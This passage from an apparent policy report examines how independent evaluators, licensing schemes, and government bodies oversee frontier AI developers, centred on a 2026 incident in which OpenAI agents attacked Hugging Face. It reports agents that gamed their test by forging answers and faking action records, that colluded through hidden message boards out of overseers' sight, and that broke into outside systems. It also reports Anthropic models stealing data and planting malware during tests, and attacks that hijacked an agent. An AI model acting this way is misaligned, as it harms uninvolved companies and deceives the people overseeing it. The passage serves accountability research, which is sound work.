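Anthropic also changed its policy's threshold for automated AI research between its February and August risk reports. METR had criticised the February report for neglecting acceleration short of full automation, and that criticism may have contributed to the change. But Anthropic had its own reasons to revisit the subject as its models improved, and the order of events is weak evidence of influence. The same caution applies to Dario Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down, which came while METR was still gathering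 its evidence.

None of these cases shows an evaluator delaying a release. The evaluators may have influenced decisions that neither they nor the companies have made public, as the Dutch supervisory boards sometimes did by commenting on early drafts. To show that its advice changed a decision, an evaluator would need to record what the company had planned before receiving that advice.

The embedded projects at OpenAI will take time to produce findings. SecureBio's review at Anthropic could be an interesting test because the chapter it is examining includes a serious fault that Anthropic itself disclosed. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats over about eleven months, ending in April 2026. If SecureBio can establish whether the repair is adequate, and Anthropic lets it publish the answer, readers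 will not have to rely on the company's account alone.

Even then, SecureBio could not require a better fix. The changes in the table were all voluntary. METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed a threshold, but Anthropic wrote that threshold and decides whether it has crossed it and what to do next. Critics quoted by Mowshowitz complain that Anthropic's current policy dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's reviews therefore depended on Anthropic's invitation, and so does any correction that follows from them.

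## Who pays, chooses and checks the evaluators?

METR takes no fees from AI developers, but it still needs their permission to work, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Several proposals would put evaluators under supervision, and some have become law, but most would still let developers choose their own evaluators.

### Small organisations with new money

The leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC (2026). It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

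Evaluators find it harder to hire researchers than to raise money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, complained of struggling to hire enough researchers despite the organization's new funding. Developers can pay much more. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in fields such as economics and philosophy. He thinks access may tempt experts even more than money, since much of what they want to study happens inside the companies.

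Some tests are also expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said his team would have to buy information about serious, unpublished software flaws to test responsibly whether a model could exploit them. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid against him.

Commercial evaluators get money from customers and investors. Vals AI, which measures how well models perform tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

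### What refusing payment leaves in place

An evaluator can depend on a developer for money. Even if it refuses payment, it may still need the developer's permission to do its work and the goodwill of a small professional circle that includes the developer's staff.

Accenture is the clearest case of financial dependence. Anthropic pays it for the evaluation and also has an agreement with it to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, says that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the leading developers, be owned by a developer, or receive any payment that depends on the findings. Accenture's promotion agreement seems to break the condition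 on other business, unless it is too small to count as significant.

METR's funding rules are stricter and seem to have tightened. Elizabeth Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR has since said that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' models. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided this. METR admits that free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

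Donors could in principle pay for the computing, but only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model. In the earlier model of an auditor deciding whether to soften a report, V stood for the future profits from a client. A non-profit has no profits to lose, but it still values future access, so V stays above zero even when there is no fee.

SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model shows how little evaluators can demand from developers. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before the release, although by the evaluators' own standard an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its test to fit, but then got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining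 power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

The professional ties are harder to measure. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces connections among AI companies, evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. He finds that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then worked for a charity that funds AI safety.

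Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an evaluator of oil companies with similar ties to BP and Shell. The question is fair, but he does not show that these ties changed a finding, and it isn't obvious which way they would bias one. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer a reassuring report, while one who fears AI might prefer an alarming one. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would also rule out many of the people who know how to test a model.

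METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, sets a sensible test. Staff must write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction. Even so, METR's dependence on access has not stopped it from publishing findings that were unwelcome to Anthropic.

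### When the test itself goes wrong

An independent evaluator can still be careless. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies during security tests run with Irregular, an AI security company. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, attribute the break-ins to a contractor they do not name, which accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. In one case a model stole data, and in another it planted malware.

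Nobody detected the break-ins until months later, when Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The contractor's mistake was therefore only part of the failure. Anthropic was running its own models in an environment someone else had set up, and whatever supervision it had did not reveal that the models were reaching real companies. When two organisations share a test like this, each can easily assume the other has checked the connection. INPO's president had a similar worry about the extra monitors at Peach Bottom.

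Freedman and Hadfield argue that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or made them public. This is a little too strong for the Hugging Face attack, since the victim's security team noticed suspicious activity itself. The claim seems right about the three companies, at least as far as formal oversight goes.

Rules about fees and shareholdings would not have prevented these break-ins, because the problem was competence and supervision. Someone would have had to inspect the test before it began, or read a sample of the records soon afterwards. The case also complicates Brundage and colleagues' proposal for legal "safe harbors" to protect auditors who act in good faith. They want these protections to depend on following established best practice and to leave no gap in liability. Those conditions matter a great deal when a test can harm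 a company that never agreed to take part.

### A standard the evaluators wrote

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of 12 research organisations, including METR and Transluce. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent and includes a checklist about how the evaluation took place and any conflicts of interest the evaluators had. Evaluators adopt the standard voluntarily and publish their checklist answers. SecureBio's answers disclosed that it had four days to test Astra, which the public might not otherwise have learned.

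Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in the standard. Evaluators must say whether their evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether staff recently left one or have a job offer. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing Anthropic's research speed, and METR could still correctly answer "no" on simultaneous employment. METR apparently told readers more than the standard required, since Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have left them out.

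Academic journals have closed this gap by also asking about past interests. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, considers competing interests relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission. A similar question in AEF-1 would have covered a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI and then worked on a report evaluating the company. Bak-Coleman says the checklist for that report did not mention the researcher's previous job.

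AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid control by the developer's competitors. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still owns its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under the standard but could continue the work. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. An investor in one developer might still benefit from bad news about another, and OpenAI might reasonably worry about where its secrets could go.

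Other gaps concern donors' shareholdings and evaluators' hope of future access. More disclosure could address the shareholdings, but evaluators would still depend just as much on being invited back. The Forum also has an interest in the standard because its members are the evaluators who have to meet it. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce. Nobody outside the profession routinely checks whether the answers are true, and an evaluator that gives a bad answer faces no set penalty.

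### A supervisor of auditors, and a common fund

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that inspects American accounting firms. This non-profit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. They expect a private body to update its standards faster than a government agency could. Separately, they want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of audit quality.

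This would add a credible threat that AEF-1 lacks, but the PCAOB also has compulsory funding. An AI supervisor that relied on donations from developers could lose its funding in a dispute with them, as the Public Oversight Board did with the profession it oversaw. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

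Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, offer one such way. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a company spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, that is

0.0005 × $19 billion ≈ $10 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

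Koivula and Tlaie compare these sums to the audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, rotate assessors after a set period, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

Under the fund, developers would no longer choose their assessors or pay them directly. But Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, should start the fund and provide its first money. Developers could stop contributing if they disliked the results, unless a law made them pay. The fund also could not force a company to admit an assessor. Its proposed sanctions against companies that retaliate would help only if those companies had something to lose by leaving the scheme.

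### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has developed a more ambitious idea called regulatory markets. A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as keeping the risk of a catastrophe below some level. It licenses private organisations to write the detailed rules and check that developers follow them. Developers must buy this oversight from one of these organisations, which compete for their business. The government supervises the private regulators and holds them responsible for meeting its standards.

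Licensed private regulators would spare legislators from writing technical rules that could be out of date within months. They could also attract experts by paying more than a government agency, and a developer unhappy with a slow or clumsy regulator could move to another. Bills based on this idea call these regulators independent verification organisations. Fathom, a non-profit led by Andrew Freedman, wrote model legislation for them.

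In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Fathom helped draft the bill, and OpenAI supports its provision on verifiers. It had not become law when CNBC described it in October.

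California has moved faster, although accounts of one of its bills conflict. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, reports that SB 813 failed in the 2026 session. CNBC later reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills in September, one creating a "first-in-the-nation framework" for verifiers and the other a state registry of AI auditors. These descriptions match SB 813 and AB 1405, so the essay was probably written before a late revival of SB 813. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both of the bills Newsom signed.

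In the version that AI Frontiers describes, SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The signed version may differ. This kind of protection gives developers a strong reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. If its checks are too weak, people harmed by an AI system could lose both their legal claim and the protection of a proper audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

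Connecticut passed a more cautious law in the spring of 2026. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers for a multi-year pilot. Their certification will help a company in court but won't fully shield it. Virginia has only told a state commission to study the idea.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. It does not adopt the licensing model, but it goes further than a voluntary scheme because developers cannot decline to be audited. Developers will still commission the audits themselves, and a summary may leave out the evidence readers need to judge the conclusion. Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI,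 a research institute that endorsed the bill, argues that rules of this kind require audits to be secure and private without explaining how to achieve this. She also wants legislators to require deep access.

### Whether developers should choose their referees

AI Frontiers objects that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers under most of these schemes. A certifier that fails a developer could lose that developer's business to a more lenient one. Competition, which supporters expect to improve standards, could then lower them, as it seems to have done among garages testing cars in New York.

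Supporters answer that the licence changes the verifier's incentives. Because the government can put a verifier out of business, the verifier risks more by filing a false report than by angering a client. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

How well this works depends partly on how many clients the verifier has. Suppose that a verifier has n equally valuable clients, each worth V in future profits. An honest report has a chance q of losing one client, while a false report has a chance p of costing the verifier its licence and therefore all n clients. Lying pays if

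qV > p × nV

which simplifies to

p < q ÷ n

If q is 0.5, a verifier with ten clients has a reason to be honest once the chance of losing its licence exceeds 5%. With two clients the chance has to exceed 25%, and with one it has to exceed 50%. There are only a few leading AI developers, so a specialised verifier might have very few clients. A government would then have to inspect its work often or add heavy fines. (The calculation leaves out professional pride and the verifier's reputation with other customers, which should make honesty somewhat more attractive.)

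Gujarat's environmental auditors needed a licence, but many still invented their readings because the regulator seldom checked. Public companies cannot decide for themselves whether their accounts deserve a clean audit, as Freedman and Hadfield point out, but they do choose and pay their auditors, which is the arrangement AI Frontiers objects to. The better argument for licensed verifiers is that financial audits improved when a public board began to inspect them, even though companies still chose their auditors. The FRONTIER Act could work in the same way if federal overseers regularly re-examine verifiers' work, but it could work more like the old system in Gujarat if they only hand out licences and read reports.

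AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the risk of a disaster can lose its own money, so it has a reason to look for faults honestly. The nuclear industry's insurer already considers INPO's scores. But an insurer loses no more than the policy limit. If an AI system caused $100 billion of damage and the policy covered $1 billion (invented figures), the insurer would bear 1% of the cost and have little reason to care about the rest. Koivula and Tlaie note that AI risks could be global and affect many customers at once, which makes them difficult to insure. Freedman and Hadfield think insurers need trusted outside assessments before they can price these risks. Insurance may therefore work better as an addition to licensed verifiers than as a replacement.

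### Which remedies the schemes adopt

None of the AI schemes clearly combines random assignment, central payment and back-checks, as the Gujarat experiment did.

| Scheme | Status | Random assignment | Central payment | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary; in use | No | No | No |
| Supervisor of auditors | Proposal | No, but standard terms would limit shopping | Not settled; Brundage and colleagues want alternatives explored | Partly, through assessments of audit quality |
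| Pooled fund | Proposal | Partly; the fund chooses, though not by lottery | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | No; developers would retain a verifier | No | Only if federal overseers re-examine verifiers' work |
| SB 813, as AI Frontiers describes it | Apparently signed in September 2026 | No | No | Unclear |
| AB 1405 | Apparently signed in September 2026 | No; it creates a registry | No | Unclear |
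| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits from 2028 | No; developers commission audits | No | Unclear |

Legislators could combine these schemes fairly easily. For example, Illinois could keep its compulsory audits but have developers pay into a fund, which would assign an auditor from a register like California's. A supervisor could then repeat part of each audit if the law gave it the same access as the original auditor.

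The shortage of evaluators makes random assignment harder than it was in Gujarat. Suppose six organisations have the skill to audit a particular developer. If two have recently worked for it and two have investors who own part of a rival, only two remain, and the developer has a good chance of guessing which it will get. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules make the remaining auditors more trustworthy but leave fewer to choose from. A government that wants both independence and random assignment would therefore probably have to pay to train new auditors before it could rely on either.

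## How does government scrutiny of AI developers compare?

A government can in principle demand evidence that a developer would withhold from an invited evaluator. But the public bodies with the most experience testing AI models lack that power, and most of the bodies that have it are new to the subject. Outside evaluators, members of Congress, a federal agency and the state of California all looked into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so their scrutiny can be compared fairly directly.

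### Institutes that test by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both get access to unreleased models by agreement. In August 2024, CAISI, then under a different name, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. A developer can still refuse to share a model, share it only shortly before launch, or withhold training data and internal records. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not let the British institute test their models before release, several months after the government announced plans for such tests.

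The institutes publish some of their findings. In late 2024, for example, they released joint reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They share others only with the developer, partly because some details would be dangerous to publish. Public documents do not fully explain how far a developer can object to publication.

An institute needs no permission to test a model that anyone can download. This allowed CAISI to publish a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. The same approach does not work for models that a company keeps to itself.

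Testing by agreement can lead to quick repairs. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the AI itself could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of being told. It also said that the British institute had sent more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these led to fixes. This is one of the better examples of an outside tester getting something changed, although the evidence comes from OpenAI, and companies want to fix security flaws in their products anyway.

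### Authorities that can compel

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and can fine a company that gives misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. This evaluation may include access to source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has begun with binding requests for information, the mildest of these powers.

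The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. It is less clear whether the Act covers a research prototype that never leaves the developer's own computers, and a prototype like that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on what developers report. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The incident reports are confidential, and the first public summary is not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much developers have reported.

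The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either at Hugging Face. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies.

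New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. Its fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York cannot use these powers until the law takes effect in January 2027.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

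Most of what is known about what happened next comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents with little chance of passing their own task agreed to ruin it in experiments that might help the others.

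The agents had quickly worked out how to forge the answers. But they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. They also developed ways to falsify the records, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained at least one faked action. All the faked actions that the investigators noticed were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

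These facts are important, and a senator's staff probably could not have established them. The investigators also worked fast, publishing on 26 August, four weeks after they agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July.

The investigation was limited to seven questions agreed between OpenAI and the investigators, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they cooperated, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the company had handled the incident, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but neither was in scope.

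The investigators also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had locked it away after the attack. OpenAI supplied the data, and the investigators could request more but could not search the company's systems themselves. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The three investigators were due to spend only two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they identified gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered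 the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. They revised the report substantially because of the later visits. These investigators depended on OpenAI's willingness to have them back, whereas one with legal authority could have insisted on the fuller data from the start.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise in the text. That statement is useful but covers only the material they saw.

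### AI agents investigating AI agents

Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so three people could not read them in six days. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators spot-checked where they could. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had to defer substantially to the AI.

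The choice of model makes this worse because GPT-5.6 Sol was itself responsible for about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

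Greenblatt later wrote that the AI's output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported. The broad findings are probably reliable, since they rest on message counts and on transcripts the investigators could sample. The account of the agents' goals deserves more caution. A second analysis with a different company's model would have been a sensible check, although it is unclear from the report whether OpenAI would have allowed it.

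Government investigators will face the same problem. They can subpoena the transcripts, but they still have to work out what the transcripts mean. A regulator without its own trusted tools may end up analyzing them with a model from the company it is investigating.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published a separate 37-page report on the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it covered what happened before and after the period that METR and Redwood had examined. The outside investigators had not seen the report before publication and did not check its claims. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI said it had engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI and advisers it had engaged for much of what happened.

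The METR and Redwood report had some independence from OpenAI. It contains plenty that was embarrassing to the company, and the investigators described their own limits more candidly than most auditors do. One commenter on LessWrong went too far in arguing that nobody could call the report independent in any sense, but the criticism of its terms is fair. OpenAI had just let its agents attack another business, yet it could redact the report, could decline to invite the investigators again, and was deciding which questions outsiders could ask.

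METR had already urged AI companies in July to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones more deeply. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations or at least review them (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

### What officials did

Government inquiries were slower to start and have taken longer to produce results. The table shows the number of weeks since 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack.

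| Overseer | Formal step | Weeks after disclosure | Legal power | New facts made public | Result by late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | Report, 26 August | 5 | None | The scale of the attack, its purpose and the faked records | Senators cited the findings |
| Senate subcommittee | Letter, 9 September | 7 | Congress can issue subpoenas, but this inquiry began with a letter | None in the letter | No known change at OpenAI |
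| Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenas, mid-October | 12 | Can demand documents and testimony, and can sue | None announced with the subpoenas | Investigation continuing |
| California attorney general | Lawsuit, 16 November | 17 | Can issue subpoenas and ask a court for orders and penalties | OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control | No ruling |

Congress acted first but without much force. House members asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August, and the company supplied only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). One of those members, Greg Casar, complained that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney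 General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, then sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for records on how it handled rogue AI activity, with a deadline of 1 October (Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). His letter relied heavily on METR and Redwood's findings. He also criticised the limits on their work, noting that they could not query the main model and that OpenAI had redacted details about it.

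Hawley alleged that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that the METR and Redwood assessment did not determine when OpenAI learned of the misbehavior. That question lay outside the scope OpenAI had agreed to. A narrow investigation can therefore leave a company facing an accusation it might have been able to disprove.

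Senator Chris Van Hollen instead asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI replied to both senators by pointing to its investigation and published report (Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). An unnamed source said that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that it planned to seek testimony from top executives (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The FTC's main legal question is whether the companies deceived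 or unfairly harmed consumers. A company could in principle run dangerous experiments without doing either, so consumer law is an awkward tool for overseeing such experiments.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR. This does not mean that METR did anything wrong, since an evaluator may simply hold useful evidence. But it could affect later evaluations, because a regulator that can obtain an evaluator's notes can learn the developer's secrets from them. That gives the evaluator's findings more power, but it also gives the developer a reason to show the evaluator less. American accountants had a similar worry when they kept peer reviewers away from audits under litigation.

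### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already examining OpenAI and Anthropic in September, as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company in November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and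 that OpenAI has worked constructively with the attorney general's office (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

No court has ruled on California's allegations against OpenAI. The state says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Some may have been minor.

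Getting that number required asking how often this had happened and being hard to ignore, but no special knowledge of AI. METR and Redwood had the skill to understand the incidents, but their terms did not allow them to ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as a single violation by both named defendants, the penalty would be

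80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

This sum is roughly what the AI analysis for the METR and Redwood report cost. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for instance by the number of people a statement misled. But a court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalty. A judge could require better monitoring or restrict certain tests, which no invited evaluator can do.

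The case may take years, and OpenAI could replace its models several times before it ends. Judges also have limited ability to decide how a company should contain an AI agent. They would need expert witnesses, and many people with the necessary knowledge work for developers or for evaluators that depend on those developers.

Before California sued, OpenAI had, by its own account, strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and created a framework for identifying misbehaviour by its agents (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). It announced agreements with four embedded evaluators on the day of the lawsuit, but it had been negotiating them for weeks, so the lawsuit did not cause them. The company linked the agreements to the White House accord, though the investigations may have added pressure.

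### The breach in Australia

California's complaint also cites incidents abroad. IBTimes UK reports an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Australian parliamentarians have held a hearing on OpenAI's breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

A public hearing can make a company answer questions in front of the people its failure affected, which the American investigations had not done by November. In Bovens's terms, it provides the debate as well as the account. A parliamentary committee can criticise a company and recommend a law, but it cannot order the company to change a safeguard. Australia's parliament also has little practical means of forcing an executive to travel from California, though a company that needs the government's goodwill or business may attend anyway.

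### Do public bodies lack the skill?

The state testing institutes do understand advanced AI, although a common argument for relying on private evaluators is that governments do not. By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff, about twice as many people as METR employed in total the following year. The repairs to ChatGPT Agent also suggest that CAISI's testers could find flaws that OpenAI's engineers had missed.

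The argument is stronger for legislators, courts and consumer regulators. Hawley's inquiry drew on METR and Redwood for its technical facts, and California drew partly on reports by OpenAI and others. But officials can use an investigation without being able to reproduce it if they have enough expertise to know what is missing. Hawley's letter correctly identified several gaps.

The opposite claim, that invited evaluators lack power, is better supported. METR and Redwood could not broaden the questions, run the main model or verify any repairs. Their findings still had influence because people with more authority used them. This is an example of the shadow of hierarchy, and it depended on publication, since senators could not have quoted the report if OpenAI had received it privately.

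| Overseer | Expertise | Speed | Access | Disclosure | Power to force change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluators | High | Weeks | Whatever the developer agrees to | Often detailed, subject to redaction | None directly |
| State testing institutes | High | Weeks, if the developer shares the model in time | By agreement, except for models anyone can download | Selective | None directly |
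| Regulators | Uneven, but they can hire experts | Months | Can compel documents and sometimes testing | Often confidential until they act | Can be strong |
| Courts | Low without expert witnesses | Years | Can order each side to hand over evidence | Mostly public, with some evidence sealed | Strong, if the state proves its case |

Legal power does not guarantee access either. If California's allegations are true, OpenAI answered the state's subpoena less fully than it answered three invited researchers. A company may speak freely to people who want to understand an incident, but call its lawyers when someone wants to punish it for one. The New York Fed examiners who avoided tough questions feared this reaction. However, the researchers had better access only on questions OpenAI had accepted, and a court can eventually punish a company for withholding evidence.

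### Dividing the work
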